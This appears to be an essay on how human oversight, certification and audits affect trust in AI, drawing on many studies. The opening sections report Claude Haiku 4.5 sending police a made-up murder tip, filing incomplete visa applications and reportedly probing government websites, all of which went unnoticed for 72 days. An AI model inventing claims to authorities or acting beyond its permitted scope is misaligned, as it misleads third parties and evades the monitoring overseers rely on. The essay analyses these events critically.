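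On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a form for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description of the killer (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. In another case, Claude filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them (Stan, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, 2026).

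The Philadelphia police knew nothing about Claude's false tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They made the case public before Anthropic's report appeared, calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and saying that the company must strengthen its safeguards. They said their own precautions had limited the harm but did not make it less serious that an AI had posed as a person with knowledge of a homicide.

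Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, though Landymore gives the date as 8 October. A promise to publish incidents is therefore of little use without monitoring that finds them.

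Stan reports that Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies, and that federal officials then said AI companies must notify those affected by such incidents and fix the problems. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. It also said it was changing how it trains its models.

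Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases as "minimal", but the headlines were more dramatic. Landymore's described the police as "furious", and Moon's (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, led with the most alarming behaviour. Someone who saw only Moon's headline would probably think worse of Claude than someone who read the company's summary. But headlines mainly reflect what editors think will attract attention, so they don't measure how much the public trusted Anthropic before or after the report.

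Readers could reasonably trust Claude less with a web browser after the incident, since the model made up evidence in a murder case without being asked to. The evidence about the company is mixed. It took more than two months to notice, but then it told the police about a message that they had filed as spam and would probably never have traced to an AI. Admitting to something that would otherwise have stayed hidden is better evidence of honesty than confirming what is already public. People who first heard of the incident from an angry police statement may not have seen the company's disclosure as a sign of honesty.

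The number of incidents a company publishes is also a poor guide to its safety. Suppose one company's AI causes 100 incidents in a year, and the company finds 60 and publishes them all. A rival's AI causes 300, but the rival finds 30 and publishes 10. The first company appears to have had six times as many incidents as its rival, although it had a third as many. If the public judges companies by these counts, it will punish the one that searches more thoroughly and publishes more of what it finds. Rules requiring every company to monitor its systems and report incidents in the same way would make the comparison fairer.

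### Staged audits and selective reporting

Published information can mislead people even if it is all true, because companies usually choose what to publish. Anthropic decided which incidents to describe and how much to reveal. It left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names, most of the cases are hard for outsiders to check. They could check the Philadelphia tip only because the police had their own record and spoke about it. A month earlier, in a report on more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had released a transcript of Claude's actions so that other researchers could build on its analysis. Researchers can use the transcript to dispute Anthropic's interpretation, though Anthropic again decided whether to release it.

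Audits raise the same problem. In an invented example, half of all AI systems are good, and an audit passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If every company must commission one audit and publish the result, a system that passes has a 75% chance of being good. Now suppose companies can commission five audits and publish only a favourable one. Practically every good system will pass at least once, but so will 83% of the bad ones, assuming the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. A system with a published pass then has only a 55% chance of being good, hardly better than the 50% people would have assumed without an audit.

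Every auditor in this example is honest and careful, but the public never sees the failed audits. Someone who learned that a system had passed one audit and failed four would be almost certain that it was bad. Companies could solve this by publicly registering each audit before it starts and publishing the result whatever it is, much as researchers preregister experiments.

Registration would not stop a company from staging an audit. It could give the auditor a more careful version of the software than its customers use, or supply only easy cases. Volkswagen did something like this with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Auditors can make this harder by testing the product without warning, as ordinary customers, but many companies restrict access to their systems to protect trade secrets, privacy or security.

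Some researchers are developing cryptographic and statistical methods that they hope will get around these restrictions. A company could use them to prove a specific claim about its AI without giving outsiders full access. For example, it might prove that a model achieved a certain score on a test without revealing the model. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that these methods depend on unexamined assumptions that developers need to turn messy governance problems into something a computer can check. In their view, the resulting errors are systematic and leave loopholes for dishonest companies, so people may end up trusting a verification process that does not deserve it.

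The argument is about how such methods can fail, not how often companies exploit the loopholes or whether the public has heard of the methods. The accuracy scores in the market experiment illustrate the danger. Every score was genuine, so even with a perfect proof of each one, a third of the bad systems would still have looked as good as the best. Paris and colleagues want researchers to combine technical verification with other kinds of checks. For instance, an inspector who watched a hospital use its software for a week might notice that it fails on the hospital's older scanners, which no proof about a test score would reveal.

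## What happens to trust when an overseen system fails?

Most of the experiments on labels and reviewers measured trust before participants had seen the AI make a mistake. Once people have used an AI, how well it works matters more to them than whether somebody certified it, and a certificate can make poor performance more disappointing. If a human was supposed to check the AI, people may also blame that human. It is much less clear whether the organisation loses more trust than it would have with no human involved, or whether it can win trust back by adding oversight afterwards.

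### A certified AI that makes mistakes

In *Certified But Imperfect* (2026), Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues measured trust before and after 644 participants used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers varied whether the AI was certified and how reliable it was. The figures here come from a consultancy's summary of the paper, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, so they are less certain than figures from the paper itself.

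Before using the AI, participants rated their trust in the certified version at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.19 for the uncertified version. They were also slightly less vigilant towards the certified version (3.67 compared with 3.87). Trust also rose in most other experiments on labels, but in a 2024 experiment Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally made no difference.

After participants had used the AI, certification no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance. The AI's reliability was the strongest predictor of both. But when a certified AI performed badly, participants reported a bigger gap between their expectations and its performance, and this gap was linked to lower trust.

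OwnYourAI describes this as a sharper decline in trust, but an AI can lose more trust than another without ending up less trusted. If both versions of the unreliable AI had ended at 2.50, trust would have fallen by 1.03 points for the certified one and 0.69 for the uncertified one, because the certified one started higher. A company deciding whether to get a certificate should care more about where trust ends up than about how far it falls. The results are good evidence that a label's early advantage fades with use, but weaker evidence that a label leaves a failing AI less trusted. The label lowered trust only through disappointment, and that effect may have been too small to show in the overall difference between the two groups.

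People who watch an AI less closely because of an oversight label will miss some of its mistakes, and a mistake that nobody notices does not lower trust. The label could therefore protect the AI's reputation for a while, even as the missed mistakes harm its users.

Certification also improved some decisions. People with an unreliable AI followed its correct advice more often if they thought it was certified. Researchers usually measure this by counting how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. After a few bad experiences, a user may ignore an AI altogether, even when it is right, and a certification label may persuade some users to keep listening.

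But a person who accepted every piece of advice would get a perfect score on this measure. Suppose a user and an AI each judge 100 images, each is right about 60 times, and their mistakes are unrelated. In about 24 cases the user is wrong and the AI is right, and in about 24 others the reverse is true. If a label makes the user 10 percentage points more likely to switch in both kinds of case, it adds about 2.4 correct answers and 2.4 wrong ones. The label helps only if it increases acceptance of good advice more than acceptance of bad advice.

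### From surprise to distrust

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) examined how a mistake reduces trust. Its 218 participants assessed six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They read each applicant's CV and saw an algorithm's estimate of how suitable the applicant was, from 0% to 100%. For three applicants, the estimate matched a standard based on the judgement of graduate students in industrial and organisational psychology. For the other three, it was 40% too low. After each estimate, participants rated the applicant themselves and said how much they trusted the algorithm and whether its estimate was what they expected.

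The researchers propose that people start out expecting the algorithm's estimates to be accurate and form their own impression of the applicant from the CV. If the estimate is far from that impression, they are surprised. They then think the algorithm is less competent, trust it less and follow it less closely.

| | Accurate estimates | Estimates 40% too low |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation violation (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
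| Trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Perceived competence of the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| Gap between the participant's rating and the algorithm's (percentage points) | 14.7 | 26.9 |

The bad estimates raised expectation violation by 0.62 points, and each point of violation went with a drop of 0.72 points in trust. Multiplying the two gives a drop of about 0.45 points, which accounts for the whole difference in trust. The same calculation accounts for only about 5 of the 12 percentage points by which participants moved further from the bad estimates. So people can correct an AI's output without reporting much surprise. Participants also corrected the estimates only partly, since they still tended to give lower ratings when the algorithm's number was lower.

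The study provides strong evidence that inaccurate estimates lower trust, because the researchers controlled the accuracy, but weaker evidence that surprise is the reason. Participants reported their surprise and their trust at the same time, so those who already distrusted the algorithm may have been quicker to call its estimates unexpected. Hunsicker and colleagues did not measure what people expected beforehand. They had also planned to test perceived competence as the link between accuracy and trust, and switched to expectation violation only while writing the paper.

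Participants in this study could compare the algorithm's estimate with a CV, but patients and job applicants usually have nothing similar to check a decision against. A reviewer or a label raises their expectations immediately, but they are disappointed only when they experience a failure or hear about one in the news.

Even people who can check an algorithm's estimates may need to be careful with explanations of them. Half of the participants also saw bar charts explaining each estimate. They felt they understood the algorithm better, but they stayed closer to its bad estimates than people who saw no charts.

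### When the mistake happens

People can trust two AIs differently even when both make the same number of mistakes. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being military operators looking for security risks, or moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. Most saw it raise one false alarm, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Trust depended on when the mistake came and how serious it was, as well as on accuracy.

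Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by arranging an AI's outputs to "end on a high note". However, the earlier robot studies they review conflict on when mistakes do the most harm. In one, trust fell further when a robot failed at the end of a task, while in another, severe errors did more damage at the beginning. Freel and colleagues also tested only false alarms, and people may react differently to an AI that misses a real threat.

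People's trust in an AI also seems to depend more on what they see it do than on what they read about it beforehand. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK evaluated 15 cases with an AI that classified skin lesions. The cases they saw explained far more of the variation in their responses than what the researchers had told them about the AI's limitations. This agrees with the finding that reliability matters more than certification once people have used a system. It also suggests that a company can do little to prevent disappointment by publishing a list of its AI's weaknesses.

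### Should a failure do more harm if there was an overseer?

People who trusted a service more because it had an overseer have more trust to lose, but they shouldn't necessarily end up trusting it less than a service that never had one. In an invented example, patients believe every prescription service is either good or bad, and that bad ones get 10% of prescriptions wrong. They think 90% of services with a reviewer are good, compared with 70% of those without one. A patient's first prescription then turns out to be wrong. The table shows how confident the patient should now be that the service is good, according to Bayes' rule.

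| Service | Errors the patient expects from a good service | Probability that it is good, before the error | After the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 1% | 70% | 19% |
| Reviewer | 1% | 90% | 47% |
| Reviewer who should catch almost everything | 0.1% | 90% | 8% |

If patients expect good services to make the same number of errors with or without a reviewer, they will still trust the reviewed service more after an error. But if they expect a good reviewer to catch almost everything, an error is much stronger evidence that the service is bad, and they will trust it less than the unreviewed one. So a company that promises its doctors catch nearly every mistake takes a bigger risk than one that only says they check.

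The calculation leaves out any anger at having been misled. It also assumes patients learn of one error in their own treatment. A newspaper story about one error in a million prescriptions should hardly change their estimate, though it may well change how they feel.

The safeguard itself can also fail. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images on social media, found that people's trust was fragile if the labels were sometimes wrong. People might lose trust in certification labels in the same way.

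### Who gets the blame?

M.C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a medical chatbot that recommends a medicine the patient shouldn't take. The nurse whose job has become checking the chatbot is blamed for missing the mistake. The paper describes the same pattern in explanations of the Chernobyl disaster and the crash of Air France flight 447, which put much of the blame on the operators and the pilots. These cases show that people can be blamed this way, but not how often the public blames them.

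Experiments suggest that people divide blame according to who chose the harmful act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 160 people in the UK and the US each read one of three stories about an AI that made money by hacking bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they blamed the AI and its user.

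| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People still gave the user a good deal of blame when the AI had chosen everything. But this user was not a supervisor, and a reviewer who approved the hacking would be in a different position from the person who ordered it or the person who didn't know about it. Carro and Lagnado also found that adding the AI's developer to the story made people see the user as less of a cause, but did not change how they saw the AI. A news report that names the reviewing doctor but not the company could therefore give readers quite a different impression of what caused the harm from one that names both.

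Someone who blames an AI cannot make it pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whom people blame instead when they can no longer blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a scam that faked a kidnapping with a cloned voice. The jurors divided fault between the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

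Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user, rather than to the company, in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues calculated it. Jurors could not choose to blame a human reviewer, so we do not know how much of the AI's share a reviewer would have received. Having a reviewer to blame might reduce the blame on the victim as well as on the company, which would be fairer to the victim.

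Research on cars comes closer to the question, since a human and an automated system can share the driving. According to Nguyen and colleagues, one experiment found that when both drivers made mistakes, people reduced their blame for the automated one. Another found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. The difference may come from whether a human was there to share the blame, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

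A human who makes the final decision may not be able to pass the blame to an algorithm. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports two experiments on how people blame judges who receive an algorithm's advice. Critics had worried that judges would follow such advice too readily because they feared punishment for departing from it. The experiments, which used representative US samples, did not support the researchers' hypotheses about blame.

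Overseers may see their own responsibility differently. In Faas, Uth and colleagues' (2026) *Don't blame me*, 274 people supervised a delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI either left them all six possible actions or narrowed the choice to four, two or one. They could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People given one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those given two felt about as responsible as those given six.

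So an overseer who can only approve what the software proposes may feel little responsibility, while a patient who reads that "a doctor approved this prescription" may hold the doctor fully responsible. The participants also had only one way to make the drone safer. They made better decisions when the AI left them a single action, but no better with two than with six. Faas and colleagues did not measure how outsiders would divide the blame or what anyone thought of the organisation running the drones.

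### Does the organisation suffer more or less?

An organisation might suffer less from a failure if it had a human in the loop, because this shows that it took some care and gives the public someone else to blame. But it might suffer more, because it promised protection that did not work. The public may also blame the organisation for the reviewer's mistakes, since it hired the reviewer, set the workload and decided how much time each case would get.

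An organization could escape most of the blame for a failure and still lose people's trust. If an exhausted doctor approves a dangerous prescription, for example, patients may blame the doctor more than the clinic but still decide never to use the clinic again.

None of the blame experiments described here compares the same failure with and without a reviewer and then measures trust in the organisation. A researcher could give people the same story about a harmful decision, telling half of them that a reviewer missed the mistake and the other half that there was no reviewer. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of an AI that rejected a job applicant, asked separately how much blame the AI, its developer and the hiring company deserved. Also asking how much blame the reviewer deserved, and whether people would use the company again, would show whether the reviewer had protected the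 company or only taken some of the blame. The researcher could also vary how much time the reviewer had, since people may blame the company more if they know it allowed ten seconds per case.

### Can added oversight repair trust?

Organisations sometimes respond to a failure by adding a human. After Michigan's software falsely accused people of fraud, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud. Others restrict the AI instead, as Anthropic did when it cut off live internet access for its internal tests.

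In theory, adding an overseer should reassure people more after an AI has failed than before. After a failure, people already know that the AI makes mistakes, so adding an overseer should do little to warn them that it is unreliable. They also expect more mistakes, so they have more reason to value someone who catches them.

On the other hand, people have just learned that the organisation's judgement was poor, and may not believe its promises. They may also ask why it did not appoint a reviewer earlier. The experiments in Belgium found that promises of safeguards on government AI did little for trust even when participants had not read about a failure. A service that already had a reviewer also has to explain why a second one would catch what the first missed. It might do better to give reviewers more time, or have them decide before they see the AI's answer, and tell people about the change.

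Freel and colleagues cite a study of social robots in which attempts to repair trust, including explanations, were largely ineffective when the robot's error had serious consequences. This result may not apply to oversight, because a competent reviewer makes another error less likely, while an explanation only gives the reason for it.

Trust can also recover without any repair. In the experiment at Paderborn University, Peters and Scharlau (2025) found that trust rose after a period of bad advice, although nobody had added a safeguard. If an organisation appoints reviewers after a scandal and trust returns, it could easily give the reviewers too much credit. The software may have improved, or people may have stopped thinking about the scandal.

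A test of whether trust can be repaired would need at least one group that learns of the failure but not of any response by the company. Other groups could read that the company had added a reviewer, corrected the software or done both. If researchers asked about trust again a month later, after participants had used the service, they could also see whether any trust gained by adding the reviewer lasted after another mistake.

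## Is the trust that oversight wins deserved?

Trust in a reviewed AI is deserved if the reviewer improves its decisions or gives people something else they value, such as someone who will hear an appeal. Experiments on public trust rarely test this, because participants usually read about an imaginary reviewer. Other researchers have measured how well people check AI, and found that people often improve on a weak system but tend to make a strong one worse.

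### The case against symbolic oversight

Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux argue in their In-Mind article about the two hospitals that a human's mere presence can raise trust in an AI without improving its decisions. Patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval did not make it more accurate. They may also expect explanations or changes that the doctor cannot provide. The hospital then gains trust, and may use AI more widely, without giving patients anything in return.

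*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. Police in London, for example, believed that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the US have often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail.

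Green argues that if reviewers cannot catch a system's errors, a rule requiring reviewers mainly makes it easier to adopt bad systems. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. Green objects that a judge's discretion is unlikely to fix the errors and bias that worried the court. He thinks the court should have examined the score itself more closely.

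Green's evidence that reviewers miss errors comes from experiments and field data. He relies more on legal cases and argument for his claim that oversight rules give the public a false sense of security, and the experiments on trust support that claim only partly. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues and those in Belgium, reviewers and other safeguards did little to raise trust, and a reviewer who does not reassure people cannot give them a false sense of security. But judicial discretion did reassure the court in *Loomis*. A falsely confident court or ministry can do more harm than a falsely confident patient, because it decides whether anyone uses the system.

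### What a reviewer adds and takes away

Reviewers can do harm as well as good, because they may change correct decisions. In an invented example, an AI gets 900 of 1,000 treatment plans right, and two doctors each review all 1,000. Both correct 40 of the 100 bad plans, but Dr Adams spoils 45 of the good ones, while Dr Baker spoils 18.

| Reviewer | Bad plans corrected | Good plans spoiled | Bad plans that reach patients |
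|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or a doctor who approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Dr Adams | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Dr Baker | 40 | 18 | 78 |

Dr Adams catches as many errors as Dr Baker, but she is worse than no reviewer. Good plans outnumber bad ones by nine to one, so spoiling even a small share of the good ones can cancel out many useful corrections. Among 1,000 plans, a doctor who corrects 40 of the 100 bad ones breaks even if she spoils 40 of the 900 good ones, or about 4.4%.

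Patients who see only the words "reviewed by a doctor" cannot tell whether they have Dr Adams or Dr Baker. If both kinds of doctor are equally common, patients should expect 91.5 bad plans per 1,000, which justifies slightly more trust than an unreviewed AI deserves. That is too much trust for Dr Adams's patients and too little for Dr Baker's. A clinic that pays more to hire Dr Baker gains no extra trust, so it has less reason to hire her.

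Publishing how often the doctor agrees with the AI would not help much. Dr Adams agrees with 91.5% of the plans and Dr Baker with 94.2%, so someone who thinks a good reviewer should disagree often would choose Dr Adams. Green found a similar idea in official guidance, which warns that decisions should count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The 91% agreement rate in Doctronic's pilot also cannot show whether the physicians were right about the other 9%.

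A reviewer's value also depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a new model gets 990 of the 1,000 plans right, while Dr Baker still corrects 40% of the bad plans and spoils 2% of the good ones. She now corrects four plans and spoils about 20, so patients receive about 26 bad plans instead of the 10 they would have received without her review. A clinic that tested its reviewers once, then advertised them through several software updates, might never notice that their reviews had begun to do more harm than good.

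These totals simplify by treating all errors alike. If Dr Adams's corrections prevent dangerous drug interactions and her mistakes only delay some patients' recovery by a day, her oversight may be well worth having.

### How well people check AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

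The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds, and the AI was 73% accurate at both. On the hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

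This might explain why human involvement seemed to help so much with Michigan's fraud software. The software was wrong in 93% of the accusations it made alone, so most people could easily improve on it.

Most of those experiments tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

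AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step, so the data may contain mistakes. Picking the better performer after seeing the results also makes that performer look slightly better than it is. However, the two analyses reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different experiments, which makes that conclusion more credible. The average is still a poor guide to what would happen in any one hospital, because the experiments varied a great deal.

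Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested one way of dividing the work in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They asked Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and let them search the web. In some versions, participants also saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024.

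| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide every case with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

People were useful when the AI was unsure. When it estimated a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time. But when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Giving people a say in every case, as human-in-the-loop oversight does, therefore wasted much of what they could contribute.

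Agarwal and colleagues updated their paper in August 2026 with predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much better model. If it had web access and decided every case itself, it would be right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its estimates and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, which means a quarter more errors. The best arrangement would give people about 14% of the cases and reach 86.7%, barely better than the model alone. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. The researchers also examined 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

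Participants failed to follow good advice mainly because they overrated their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. In an earlier study, Agarwal and Moehring found that professional radiologists judged their own information well but gave too little weight to the AI's. Training reviewers to trust the AI more might therefore help radiologists but do little for amateurs, who first need to learn how often they are wrong.

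### More uptake and less accuracy

Putting a human in the loop can make people more willing to use an algorithm but worsen the results. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how well American high school students had done in a maths test. Participants chose to receive estimates from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

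Participants who could not adjust the model's estimates chose the model 66% of the time. Letting people adjust the estimates raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But the average error rose slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, a statistically significant increase.

These people changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping them. But they adjusted the least accurate estimates less often than the others (60% compared with 64%) and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

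That may be a little harsh, because participants saw the same information about each student as the model used. The largest errors were probably for students whose results were surprising given their profiles, and nothing on the screen would have shown which students those were. The rise in uptake also came from people who could make changes themselves. A patient who reads that a doctor can change an AI's prescription doesn't gain that control, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how oversight by others affects trust.

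Reviewers are more likely to help when they know something the AI doesn't. Irlenbusch describes two recent studies with contrasting results. In Ghana, fully automated screening of teachers worked better than screening by people with AI assistance, because the human evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations and reverted to their own idiosyncratic grading. In lending, people improved decisions when they corrected bad recommendations, especially when they had a lot of information to question the advice with. Irlenbusch concludes that oversight corrects errors only if reviewers have relevant extra information, a reason to use it and the authority to challenge the system. Even Green, who is generally pessimistic about oversight, cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

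The reviewer's attitude to AI may matter too. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that was right only half the time. Some believed the guidance came from an AI, and others believed it came from people. Among those who thought it came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Trust in other people made no such difference among those who thought the guidance came from people. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about AI enthusiasts could explain the result. Still, a hospital that asks its keenest users of AI to volunteer as reviewers may get people who are worse at spotting its mistakes.

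### Can the public tell good review from bad?

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) defines human intervention as the work of someone with the competence and authority to change an algorithm's output. Patients can rarely observe either. They may see a doctor's name on a prescription, but not how much time the doctor had to consider it.

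*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human reviewers tend to approve AI outputs without real scrutiny when they have many cases to get through. Mandatory checkpoints do not guarantee careful review either. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an AI system for reviewing scientific literature that had such checkpoints, yet 22 of its 63 users reported high trust in AI-generated summaries without additional checking.

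Some evidence suggests that patients respond to the quality of a review when somebody tells them about it. In the eye-clinic experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues, people cared whether the doctor formed her own opinion before seeing the AI's diagnosis. Other research supports this preference. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), wrong advice from a supposed AI affected people's judgements of defendants in a simulated legal process. Green reports that asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's suggestion can improve the final decision. But reviewers may dislike working this way. *Usable Is Not Enough* cites research in which people relied less on bad advice when the software made them think first, but gave that software lower ratings.

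In other experiments, people seemed less sensitive to what a reviewer could contribute. People in the UK did not clearly want officials more involved when a permit algorithm was less accurate, and in Belgium, promising thorough review by competent officials did little to increase trust. None of these experiments told participants how much time a reviewer had for each case, or how many errors the reviewer had corrected and introduced, so we don't know whether patients would choose Dr Baker over Dr Adams if they could see both doctors' records.

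They might well need help to do so. A patient who read that Dr Adams corrects 40% of bad plans and spoils only 5% of good ones would probably conclude that she does much more good than harm. The number of bad plans before and after her review would be harder to misunderstand.

A clinic could estimate these numbers by giving its reviewers plans it already knows to be good or bad. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in reviewers' training. A clinic could also mix them into ordinary work, as long as it kept them from reaching patients. The test cases would have to look like real ones, or reviewers would check them more carefully than the rest. The clinic should include good plans too, because Dr Adams and Dr Baker would get the same score on bad plans alone.

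Misplaced trust can also weaken other checks. People were slightly less vigilant towards a certified AI, and a pharmacist may similarly look less closely at a prescription after seeing that a doctor reviewed it. If the doctor approved whatever the AI wrote, the prescription may get less scrutiny than if the clinic had never mentioned a doctor.

### What accuracy leaves out

A human reviewer can be worth having even if the AI would make fewer errors alone. An average error rate does not measure whether patients can contest a decision, or whether anyone is held responsible if it harms them. Langer, Baum and Laux criticise the EU's AI Act for concentrating on reducing risk and neglecting how oversight could make decisions easier to understand and challenge.

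Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight focuses too much on the professional who uses the AI, and that the central question is whether the person affected can still understand, question and reshape the decision. Dr Baker could prevent a lot of errors without ever speaking to a patient. Some patients could reasonably prefer Dr Adams if she took every complaint seriously, even if she prevented fewer errors.

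But a human reviewer does not guarantee accountability. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. According to Green, the three companies behind the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that rules on human oversight encourage this kind of blame because they draw attention to front-line staff and away from the leaders who chose the system.

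A right to request human review after a decision has weaknesses too. Green points out that people must first suffer the harm, then have the knowledge and means to ask for help. Researchers can test whether such a right works by measuring how many people know about it, how long a review takes and how often it corrects a wrong decision. If the reviewer nearly always sides with the software, even when it is wrong, the right offers little protection.

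Accountability and the chance to contest a decision are good reasons for human oversight, but they don't justify oversight that is only symbolic. A doctor with no authority to change a treatment plan cannot help a patient who contests it. Some people want a human involved as a matter of respect, whatever the result, but even they would probably object if they learned that the human had only clicked a button.

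### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. Well-placed trust, which is close to what AI researchers call calibrated trust, requires evidence that people can use to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in a particular matter. Irlenbusch similarly writes that AI designers should aim for "appropriate rather than maximal trust".

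By this standard, a notice about oversight can succeed by lowering trust that was too high. Trust can also be deserved in one respect but not in another. A patient might be right to trust Dr Adams to handle a complaint fairly, but wrong to trust her to make the treatment plans more accurate.

To base trust on evidence, Green proposes that a government agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions should have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm effectively. The agency would publish this report, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. If the evidence showed that human overseers made decisions worse, the agency would have to find another arrangement or give up the algorithm.

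Such a process would put more responsibility on the people who choose the system, but few patients or benefit claimants would read the report. Most would depend on journalists, patient groups or regulators to read it, and would have to decide whether to trust them. A short notice could still give patients and claimants some of the evidence directly. Instead of "reviewed by a doctor", Dr Baker's clinic could write that about 100 in every 1,000 plans contain an error before review and 78 do afterwards. Dr Adams's clinic would have to write that 105 do afterwards, which would give it a strong reason to change how she works.
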